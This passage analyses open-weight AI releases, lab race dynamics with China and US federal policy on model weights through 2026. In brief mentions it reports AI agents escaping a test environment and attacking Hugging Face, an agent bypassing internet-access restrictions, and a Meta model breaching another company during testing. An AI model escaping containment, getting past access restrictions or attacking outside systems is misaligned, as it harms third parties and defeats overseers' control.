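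Progress had also sped up. METR, the research organisation that measures task length, worked inside Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WSOC-TV reports. By that measure, six weeks lost in late 2026 meant as much lost progress as 12 weeks would have in late 2025.

It is hard to check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the delay, in a note cited in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In Anthropic's favour, it had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries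 legal risk. Dozens of technical staff had also moved from building models to work on alignment and security, and more than 100 others were following, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October, describing the delay as a recent decision. Anthropic had therefore decided either before Meta's release or in the 11 days after it, and it was still holding to that decision six weeks later. Meta's model was probably at least eight months behind the frontier, so Anthropic's customers had little reason to switch to it.

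OpenAI also paused work for reasons unrelated to competitors' open-weight releases. In July about 1,200 of its agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, slowed its wider development work and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. In September it again stopped training its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But thezvi noted in August that Altman still meant to release Astra soon, so OpenAI was not offering the long pause Sanders had asked for.

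Google is the clearest example of a rival that kept releasing models. It released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, but Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement. The Gemini models are closed, but they are good enough that companies choosing a coding tool can buy them instead of Claude.

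Anthropic faced the same pressure earlier in the year with Mythos, a hacking model that it at first gave only to selected partners. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". No open-weight developer was close enough to take that lead. Even Kimi K3, which came out a month after the wider release, failed all of the British and American government institutes' browser tests.

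On this evidence, closed American competitors influenced company decisions in 2026 more than open models did. The evidence is mostly companies' own statements, and companies seldom announce that they held a model for less time because of competition. Open models may also have had an indirect effect through politics. Qian lists the wide use of Chinese open-weight models among the arguments people make against regulating the pace of American AI, though she doubts that wide use shows much about who leads at the frontier.

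### Spending a small lead anyway

A company with a short lead can still delay a release briefly. Anthropic delayed Mythos by four months and its next model by at least six weeks, and it remained among the leading companies. In the race model, a leader can delay somewhat whenever its lead, Δ, is positive, though a smaller lead allows less delay.

American companies might also be able to delay releases without losing much of their lead over China. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months. Distillation would help China less if American companies held their models longer before releasing them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likewise thinks the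 United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that its lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

An American release near the frontier would weaken this argument, because it would give Chinese developers a new model to learn from during the delay. If the published model were three months behind the frontier, the effective lead could be only four months, and a six-week delay would use up about a third of it.

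The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is already great enough that a company should stop even if others continue, and that its stopping would make it easier for them to stop too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post disagrees. If a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 percent chance in a rival's, it will think stopping alone is a mistake. So the disagreement is partly about how dangerous the leading company's own work is, which publishing or withholding weights does not settle. In August thezvi did not yet agree with Irving, but was less sure of that position than two weeks before.

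Most open models do not limit what other companies can withhold, because they fall well short of the capabilities those companies want to withhold. For example, a free model that writes good emails gives Anthropic no reason to release one that can break into browsers. If a closed company reaches a dangerous capability first and open models trail by *D* months, withholding it can protect the public for up to *D* months. Open models released in the meantime that lack that capability do not shorten this period unless they help someone reach it sooner.

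In cyber operations, withholding a model keeps its abilities from attackers for only a limited time. Measured lags for open models range from four to seven months, and Hammond wrote that defenders have little time to prepare for open-weight versions of Mythos. GLM-5.3 can already build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that have not yet reached users. Withholding a model that can do only this no longer keeps the ability from attackers, though companies can still delay models that can do much more.

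## Why American firms open some models and close others

American open-weight releases did little to shorten the US lead in 2025 and 2026 because they trailed the best Chinese models. Whether they keep trailing depends on why American firms publish weights. Meta, which has the longest record, opened its strongest models for two years, launched a closed one in April 2026, and published the weights of a later version six months after that.

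### Meta's Llama years

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. Outsiders then improved the model at no cost to Meta. A Stanford team trained the smallest version to follow instructions for under $600, and the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which ran the model on a laptop. More than three years later, Meta's newest open model still worked with llama.cpp, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026).

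Meta published Llama 2, with up to 70 billion weights, in July 2023. The licence allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which affected only a few very large rivals. The licence also barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve other language models.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as GPT-4, released 16 months earlier. Meta reported that training it took 30.8 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At $3 an hour, the final training run alone would have cost about $93 million. Meta gave the model away and dropped its ban on using the model's outputs to train other models.

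Zuckerberg explained why in an essay published the same day. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away did not undercut its revenue. He did not want Meta's products to depend on a competitor's closed model after seeing Apple's rules limit what Meta could do on iPhones. He also expected outside developers to make Llama better and cheaper to run. TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race* adds that small and medium-sized companies adapted Llama for marketing on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and that Meta gained more from this wide use than it would have from selling models.

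However, he never promised to open everything. In an April 2024 interview, he said Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that publishing it would be irresponsible.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025. Meta released the weights of Scout (109 billion) and Maverick (400 billion) but only previewed Behemoth, a 2-trillion-weight model meant for training smaller ones. Llama had recently passed a billion downloads, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, but the new models disappointed many developers. Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, Fortune (2026) reported. Critics also alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta reorganised its AI laboratories, paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of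 the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer.

### Muse Spark, closed and then open

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 without open weights. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

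*Meta Sparks A Price War*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta began selling access to its models for the first time with Muse Spark 1.1, at lower prices than its competitors. This weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for open models, because publishing a Muse model could now reduce Meta's sales.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had distilled it from the much larger closed Muse Spark. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier.

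Meta kept its promise on 15 October, releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open ten weeks after the closed version. Arab48 reports that the open model is version 1.2 with additional safety training, since users can run it outside the controls on Meta's own services. By then Meta was already selling Muse Spark 1.3, and on 12 October it had launched Wonder and Wonder Full, closed models that it claimed rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News.

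Muse Spark Open was further behind the frontier than behind Meta's own products. The April version's benchmark score would imply a lag of at least eight months at release, but the open model comes from the August version, which was presumably better. In announcing its own open-weight model, Amazon (2026) compared Muse Spark Open with GPT-5.5, which CAISI had tested by May. GPT-5.5 scored higher on six of seven coding tests, including a set of software tasks that Amazon had kept private, where it scored 55 percent and Muse Spark Open scored 28 percent. On the coding tests, Muse Spark Open was at least four and a half months behind when Meta released it. Amazon had a commercial reason to show a rival's model at its weakest, though the gap on its private tasks is large.

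Several motives could explain Meta's return. Fortune suggests Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument that its closed rivals lack. Patience sees a strategy for distributing models on hardware that Meta does not control, such as Apple's computers. The Indian Express describes a contest over whose models developers build on by default, and says Chinese companies were winning it by 2026. Zuckerberg says that a few companies should not control advanced AI.

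Safety played some part. Mint reports that Muse Spark Open had to meet release criteria derived from Meta's safety framework, and Patience notes that Meta announced a new independent board structure to govern its releases. But safety cannot fully explain why Meta kept a model closed in April and opened one that was probably stronger in October. Meta's position among developers seems to explain the change better.

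### What a firm gets for giving a model away

A free model helps its developer if the company also sells something that people buy more of when models are cheap. Economists call such products complements. Cheap printers, for example, increase sales of ink. Nvidia sells the chips that run models and Amazon rents them out, so both can earn money from companies that download a free model instead of paying OpenAI.

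The larger an open model is, the more reason its users have to rent computers from a cloud provider. Amazon's open model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion weights, which would fill 28 chips with 80 GB of memory each at two bytes per weight, or seven chips at half a byte. Few companies would buy that much hardware for occasional use, so many will rent it. Amazon offers Ergo on its Bedrock service for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. It also protects Bedrock customers against copyright and other intellectual-property claims over what the model writes, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

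A free model also hurts competitors that make their money by selling access to theirs. OpenRouter figures reported in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* show that the number of paid tokens it handled rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending rose only 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83 percent. The figures do not separate open models from closed ones, and newer chips and more efficient models would have cut prices anyway.

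Limited computing capacity gives Chinese developers another reason to publish weights, one that applies less to the largest American firms. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own chips (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Meta and Amazon own far more chips and can serve more of the demand for their models themselves.

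Publishing a model has a cost for its developer, because competing cloud companies can sell the model without having paid to train it. The $20 million revenue threshold in Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is meant to limit such sales. Financial Express contrasts Meta's licence with DeepSeek's licences, which let any cloud company host its models. ABC Money reports a similar $20 million limit on reselling Ergo. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint analyst quoted by UA.News, thinks that open models may bring business to a company's cloud and hardware but that the revenue remains uncertain.

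The choice between opening and closing is partly a question of timing. By the time a model is finished, the company has already spent the money on training. What it can still lose by publishing is future sales, and those shrink as newer models replace the old one. Suppose a closed model earns *m* dollars a month at launch and its sales halve every *h* months. After *t* months, the sales still to come are worth:

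1.44 × *m* × *h* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The factor 1.44 is 1/ln 2, which comes from adding up the shrinking monthly sales. If sales start at $100 million a month (*m*) and halve every three months (*h*), the model's future sales total $433 million at launch and $54 million after nine months. If publishing ends all remaining sales but brings benefits worth $60 million, such as new cloud customers and improvements by outsiders, the company should publish after about eight and a half months, when remaining sales fall to that amount. A company that sells little access to its model should publish much sooner, which may be why Meta waited only ten weeks. A company that has already lost its sales to a free Chinese model loses even less by publishing.

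The benefits of opening a model also shrink as it ages, because developers want recent models, and few people will download one that a firm has held back too long. These numbers are illustrative, but they produce the pattern seen at most large American firms, which sell their best model and give away an older or smaller one.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then kept its language models closed for six years. PYMNTS reports that the change followed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new approach was not its highest priority.

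OpenAI asked developers in the spring of 2025 what they wanted from an open model, then postponed the release that summer to run more safety tests. Altman noted that the company could not take the weights back once it had released them. On 5 August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights, 5.1 billion of them active at a time, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, both under the Apache 2.0 license. OpenAI reported that the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, a small closed model it had released in April. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model.

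OpenAI had tested the worst case by training a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a hostile user might. It judged that even this version was below the "high" danger level in its safety policy. A flagship model that had already reached that level would fail the same test, so the method favours opening models below the frontier, regardless of the company's commercial interests.

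OpenAI's position on open weights remains mixed. In July 2026 it signed an industry letter asking American policymakers to support open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). That same month Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism", as Krywko reports. Amazon's December 2026 comparison of leading open models includes none from OpenAI, which suggests that gpt-oss had no strong successor.

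Google has published its Gemma models since February 2024, building them with research from its closed Gemini models. The largest version of Gemma 3, from March 2025, has 27 billion weights and fits on a single chip. Gemma attracts developers to Google's tools without competing with Gemini for the most demanding work. Microsoft does much the same with its Phi models. Phi-4 has 14 billion weights, while Microsoft's cloud business sells OpenAI's strongest models. Neither company needs its open models to earn money directly, and neither has published one near the frontier.

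Musk's company xAI chooses which models to open by age instead of size. In August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year, and he promised to open Grok 3 about six months later. The open release therefore trailed the company's own products by about a year.

### Firms that publish their best model

Companies with no closed flagship to protect have no reason to hold back their strongest model. Reflection AI, a start-up founded in 2024 by the former DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. Beam has 501 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. The company has no reported plans to sell a closed model alongside it. Its chief executive told Constantin (2026), in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*, that people can own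 intelligence only if it is open.

Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia chips for four weeks. At $4 per chip-hour, the reinforcement learning would have cost about $28 million. Beam's scores were still rising when it ended, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Reflection can afford many more such runs. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports that the company has raised about $4.7 billion from investors including Nvidia, signed contracts worth over $7 billion for computing power until 2029, and begun training a successor. One of the contracts gives it chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Investors are therefore paying for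 the model in the hope that Reflection will later earn money from the tools it builds around Beam.

Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and sells no closed chatbot. In December 2026 it announced Nemotron 4, a family of three models, and said the middle-sized one, Super, would come out first, in early 2027. Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that the company has committed over $100 billion over five years to computing capacity for its own use, and expects to use a growing share of it to train open models. Its spending has not brought it close to the frontier. According to Amazon, Nvidia's largest earlier model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, solved 3.7 percent of the tasks in a coding test, while GPT-5.5 solved 69.2 percent. Mint also notes that when CEO Jensen Huang stepped aside for 11 days in late 2026, supporters of open models wondered whether Nvidia would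 keep supporting them without him.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. It solved 65 percent of Amazon's private software tasks, more than GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but less than GPT-6 Astra (81 percent) and Opus 5.5 (85 percent), both released in September. That suggests a release lag of three to seven months, though the lag varies by task. Ergo beat both September models on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but solved only 21 percent of a scientific test where they solved over 60 percent. Amazon chose the tests and ran most of them, and its private tasks come from its own businesses, so Ergo may do worse elsewhere.

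Amazon left its closed Nova models, which it also sells, out of the comparison, so Ergo may or may not be its best model. Amazon does not depend on Ergo or Nova for frontier sales, because it has invested billions in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through Bedrock, which also offers Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on general AI, told CNBC that customers wanted American open models because they were unsure about the security of foreign ones and about future rules (News, *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip*, 2026).

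| Open-weight model | Released | Weights | Licence | The firm's stronger closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 70 billion | Free below 700 million monthly users | None on sale |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | Free below 700 million monthly users | None on sale |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 400 billion | Free below 700 million monthly users | Behemoth, in preview |
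| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | GPT-5, two days later |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | Agreement needed to sell access above $20 million in revenue | Wonder |
| Beam (Reflection) | Announced October 2026 | 501 billion | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | Free, with a reported limit on resale | Unclear |

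Some American firms open their best models, but none of those firms leads. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, and Meta has done so since April 2026. An American open model usually trails the frontier because its developer either sells a better one or could not build one. The difference matters for a slowdown, because a company that already has a better model can quickly decide to publish it, while one that trails must first catch up.

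### If American firms slowed the frontier on purpose

If frontier progress slowed, companies that sell closed models would probably open less, because their flagships would stay valuable for longer. In the example above, if sales halved every six months instead of every three, the company would wait about 23 months before publishing instead of eight and a half. OpenAI and Google could still publish small models to attract developers, but they would lose an important reason to publish stronger ones, since they would have no better replacement to sell.

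The same holds when companies withhold finished models instead of slowing down. If a company opens each model some weeks after it starts selling it, delaying the sale also delays the open release. Competition could change this, because another company's open model might take the sales a closed firm was waiting to make.

Meta is harder to predict. Wang told Axios in September 2026 that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work over safety, although one of its models had breached another company during a test (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). If Meta opened Wonder ten weeks after launch, as it did with Muse Spark 1.2, the weights would appear around 22 December, but it has not promised to do so. If Wonder really matched the frontier in October, such a release would trail the frontier by a little over two months. With Chinese developers eight months behind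 and an absorption time of one month, it would cut the effective lead to just over three months. Meta's paid service gives it a reason not to release the weights, because it would be giving away a model that customers pay for.

In a passage of his August letter quoted by Latent Space (2026), Zuckerberg feared that a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's chips could become more powerful than everyone else combined. Someone who believes that may see a few companies holding unreleased models as a reason to publish sooner. His 2025 promise to be careful implies the opposite, and Meta has not said which concern would prevail.

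Reflection has the strongest incentive to continue releasing open models. It sells no closed model, its investors expect it to become the leading American open developer, and it has chip contracts until 2029 that it presumably has to pay for whether or not it trains anything. If frontier progress slowed, it would have time to catch up. Nvidia has a similar incentive because, if the largest laboratories trained less and bought fewer chips, it would want other customers, and good free models create them. Amazon has conflicting interests. Ergo brings customers to its cloud and its own chips, but an Ergo as good as Claude would compete with a product that Amazon resells and with a company it partly owns.

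If these firms keep working during a slowdown, their models move closer to the frontier, but so do the Chinese ones. Suppose Chinese developers trail the frontier by eight months, an American open-weight developer trails by six, and Chinese developers need a month to absorb a new release. A release then cuts the effective lead from eight months to seven. Now suppose the leading American laboratories stop for five months while everyone else continues. If the open-weight developer publishes after four months, its model is two months behind the frontier. A month later, Chinese developers have absorbed it, and their own best models trail by three months. The release again shortens the lead by one month, but this time from three months to two.

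If an American open-weight developer progressed faster than the Chinese laboratories, as Reflection and Nvidia could with more chips, each new release would give away more of the country's lead. If it progressed more slowly, a Chinese model would overtake it and its releases would no longer affect the lead. Reflection's Beam trailed the best Chinese models in coding by a wide margin in October and November 2026, so Reflection would first need to close that gap. Ergo is closer to the Chinese models, having beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them in Amazon's comparison, on the private software tasks but lost to it on most of the public tests.

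## Federal policy on open weights since 2024

The federal government has let American companies decide whether to release their models' weights. The Biden and Trump administrations both limited sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow its AI developers. Neither administration stopped American companies from publishing weights, which Chinese developers could download.

### Monitoring instead of restricting

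In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department, as part of a broad executive order on AI, for advice on models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on communications policy, collected 332 public comments and published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers models that have tens of billions of weights and could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, for example by helping amateurs make weapons.

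NTIA considered only marginal risks, which had to meet three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with a closed model. It also had to exceed the risk from search engines and other existing technology, so a toxin recipe that anyone can find online would not count. Future models had to add to the risk from weights already in circulation, because a restriction cannot recall those. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not by itself make it wise to publish another, since that reasoning lets small increases in risk add up.

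NTIA thought American open models could both help and hold back foreign developers. In mid-2024 it thought many of them were better than most closed models built abroad. A Chinese company could therefore use an American model and spend the money it saved on products or talent. It would also need fewer chips to get a model of similar strength, which would weaken American chip controls. But governments and companies that could download a good American model might not build their own, and developing countries might use fewer Chinese models. NTIA said nobody knew how much American open models added to foreign military research.

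The National Telecommunications and Information Administration's July 2024 report on open model weights considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while building the ability to respond, and promoting openness. It recommended monitoring because the evidence could not show that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Immediate restrictions would have made it harder to gather that evidence. If other countries kept publishing strong models, U.S. restrictions would not remove the risks, and investment and talent might move abroad. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software.

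NTIA wanted the government to choose warning signs in advance and decide what to do when they appeared. Its sample plan for AI-assisted weapons bases the response on who could make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If the law regulated those materials heavily, officials would do nothing.

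The agency also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. This is the release lag, *D*, of the best open model from any country. A restriction works only if it takes effect before the runway ends, because no government can remove an ability from circulation once an open model has it.

The lag may be too short for a government to act in time. NTIA delivered its advice nine months after the executive order, and by 2026 most measured lags were between four and eight months. NTIA said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a company had released a dangerous model.

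President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, but some of the monitoring continued. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI. CAISI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, much as NTIA had recommended.

### The diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much stricter policy on chips and closed models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published it on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Companies from 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips freely if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Most other countries got national quotas,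 and the strict existing rules for China stayed in place.

In the countries with quotas, a customer could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips each year without a licence. Repeating the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B on that many chips would have taken about two years, but the same customer could download the finished model in an afternoon.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. This control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Applicants could expect approval for the 18 allies and refusal elsewhere, though companies based in the United States or an allied country could send their own weights to most places without a licence. The rule did not add limits on foreigners using a model through its developer's service.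 BIS was mainly worried about theft, because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

Published weights can be copied just as easily, but BIS did not require a licence for them. It described this as its general practice and cited NTIA's report. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also gives a legal reason, which is that American export regulations do not cover published technology. A company that would have needed a licence to send its weights to a partner in India could therefore have posted them online for everyone, including Chinese developers, without one.

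BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if it passed both tests:

training operations ≥ 10²⁶, and capability > that of the best open-weight model

Suppose company A has trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and company B a weaker one with 1.5 × 10²⁶. Both are better than any open model, and both need licences. Company C then publishes a model better than B's but weaker than A's. A's model still needs a licence, but B's does not, so the rule would no longer stop B from selling its weights to a Chinese company.

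There is a good reason to lift the control once a better open model is released, since guarding a closed model's weights achieves little when anyone can download something better. But an open model can be better overall and still be worse at a particular task, such as attacking computer networks. Its release would then also lift the control on an ability that no open model had. The best open model could also be Chinese, so a release by DeepSeek could have loosened an American control.

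*The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, argues that exemptions made the weight control largely symbolic. The post is right about the weight control. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5, released seven months after the rule, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the control might not have covered even that model. The chip quotas would have had much more effect because they limited how much computing power most countries could buy.

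The weight control never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda lists the action as *Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025). The older controls on selling chips to China remained, but the government had dropped its only licence requirement for the weights of advanced models, so officials no longer had to judge which closed models were better than the best open one.

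### America's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its own policy on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which has a section on encouraging open models. The White House argued that start-ups can use these models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and that academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. It also argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that the United States therefore needed leading open models "founded on American values".

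On who decides, the plan leaves the choice to open or close a model "fundamentally up to the developer". The government's job is to create a supportive environment. The section recommends five actions:

- Agencies should help create a financial market for computing power, like the spot and forward markets for commodities. Start-ups and academics could then buy what they need without signing long contracts with the big cloud companies.
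- The government should work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing power, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme run by the National Science Foundation.
- It should turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting operation.
- The White House science office should publish a new strategic plan for federal AI research.
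- NTIA should bring companies and other groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

None of these measures pays a company to train a model near the frontier or to release the weights of one it would otherwise have kept closed. Most of the help goes to people who use models or do academic research with them.

The government acted quickly on parts of the plan. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. The foundation contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The foundation also invited bids to run a permanent NAIRR operations centre. In September CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, following a separate instruction in the plan to examine Chinese models.

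The sums are small compared with private spending. Reflection AI alone has raised about 30 times as much as the Allen Institute received. The large American releases of 2026, Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo, came from companies with commercial reasons to publish them. Competition from Chinese models probably did more than the plan to prompt these releases.

NTIA's role also changed. In 2024 it was to watch for signs that the government should restrict open weights, and a year later the White House plan wanted it to promote their use. The plan did not forbid restrictions, but its section on open models did not propose any or ask an agency to prepare them.

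### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, Washington seriously considered restricting only Chinese open weights, prompted by Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026).

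According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays Axios reporting, the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the White House had been studying such measures since 2025. Commerce officials drafted rules as early as that summer, about when the White House was praising open models in its Action Plan, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3 and White House staff changes then strengthened the officials who wanted tighter limits.

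The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, based on a New York Times investigation, describes the options that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were debating. The table adds an option from the Axios report and gives each option's probable effect on a Chinese developer, inferred from how such measures usually work.

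| Option | Who or what it would restrict | Probable effect on the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist | American exports to the company | Harder to buy American chips and software; Americans could still download its models |
| Treasury sanctions | Payments to the company and business with it | Loses American customers; copies of its weights keep working |
| Ban on American cloud companies dealing with it | Sales through their services, and perhaps computing power rented from them | Fewer customers and possibly less computing power |
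| Security and liability rules for hosts | American companies that run Chinese models | Little direct effect |

The blacklist and the cloud ban might have widened the American lead by limiting a Chinese company's access to computing power. Preventing American companies from using Kimi K3 would not have done so, because Moonshot could have kept improving the model.

Opposition came quickly. On 22 July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that cutting them off from foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still had influence with the president, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the industry letter defending open models, and executives at Microsoft, Google and Meta privately argued their case to officials.

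The Times' sources said OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI, which signed the industry letter after initially abstaining, told the paper that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei opposed a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and the measures on chips and distillation that Anthropic already favoured. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

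A ban would have hurt many American users. On 25 August, open-weight models handled 54 percent of the text passing through the AI service of Vercel, an American web-hosting company, and Chinese models had driven most of the recent increase. The figures come from *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the subject.

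The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials did not expect harsh measures before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. Three weeks after the visit, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any developer of Chinese open models on its trade blacklist over distillation, and that the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. Zhou describes a combination of limits on government purchases, technical defences by American companies and support for American open models.

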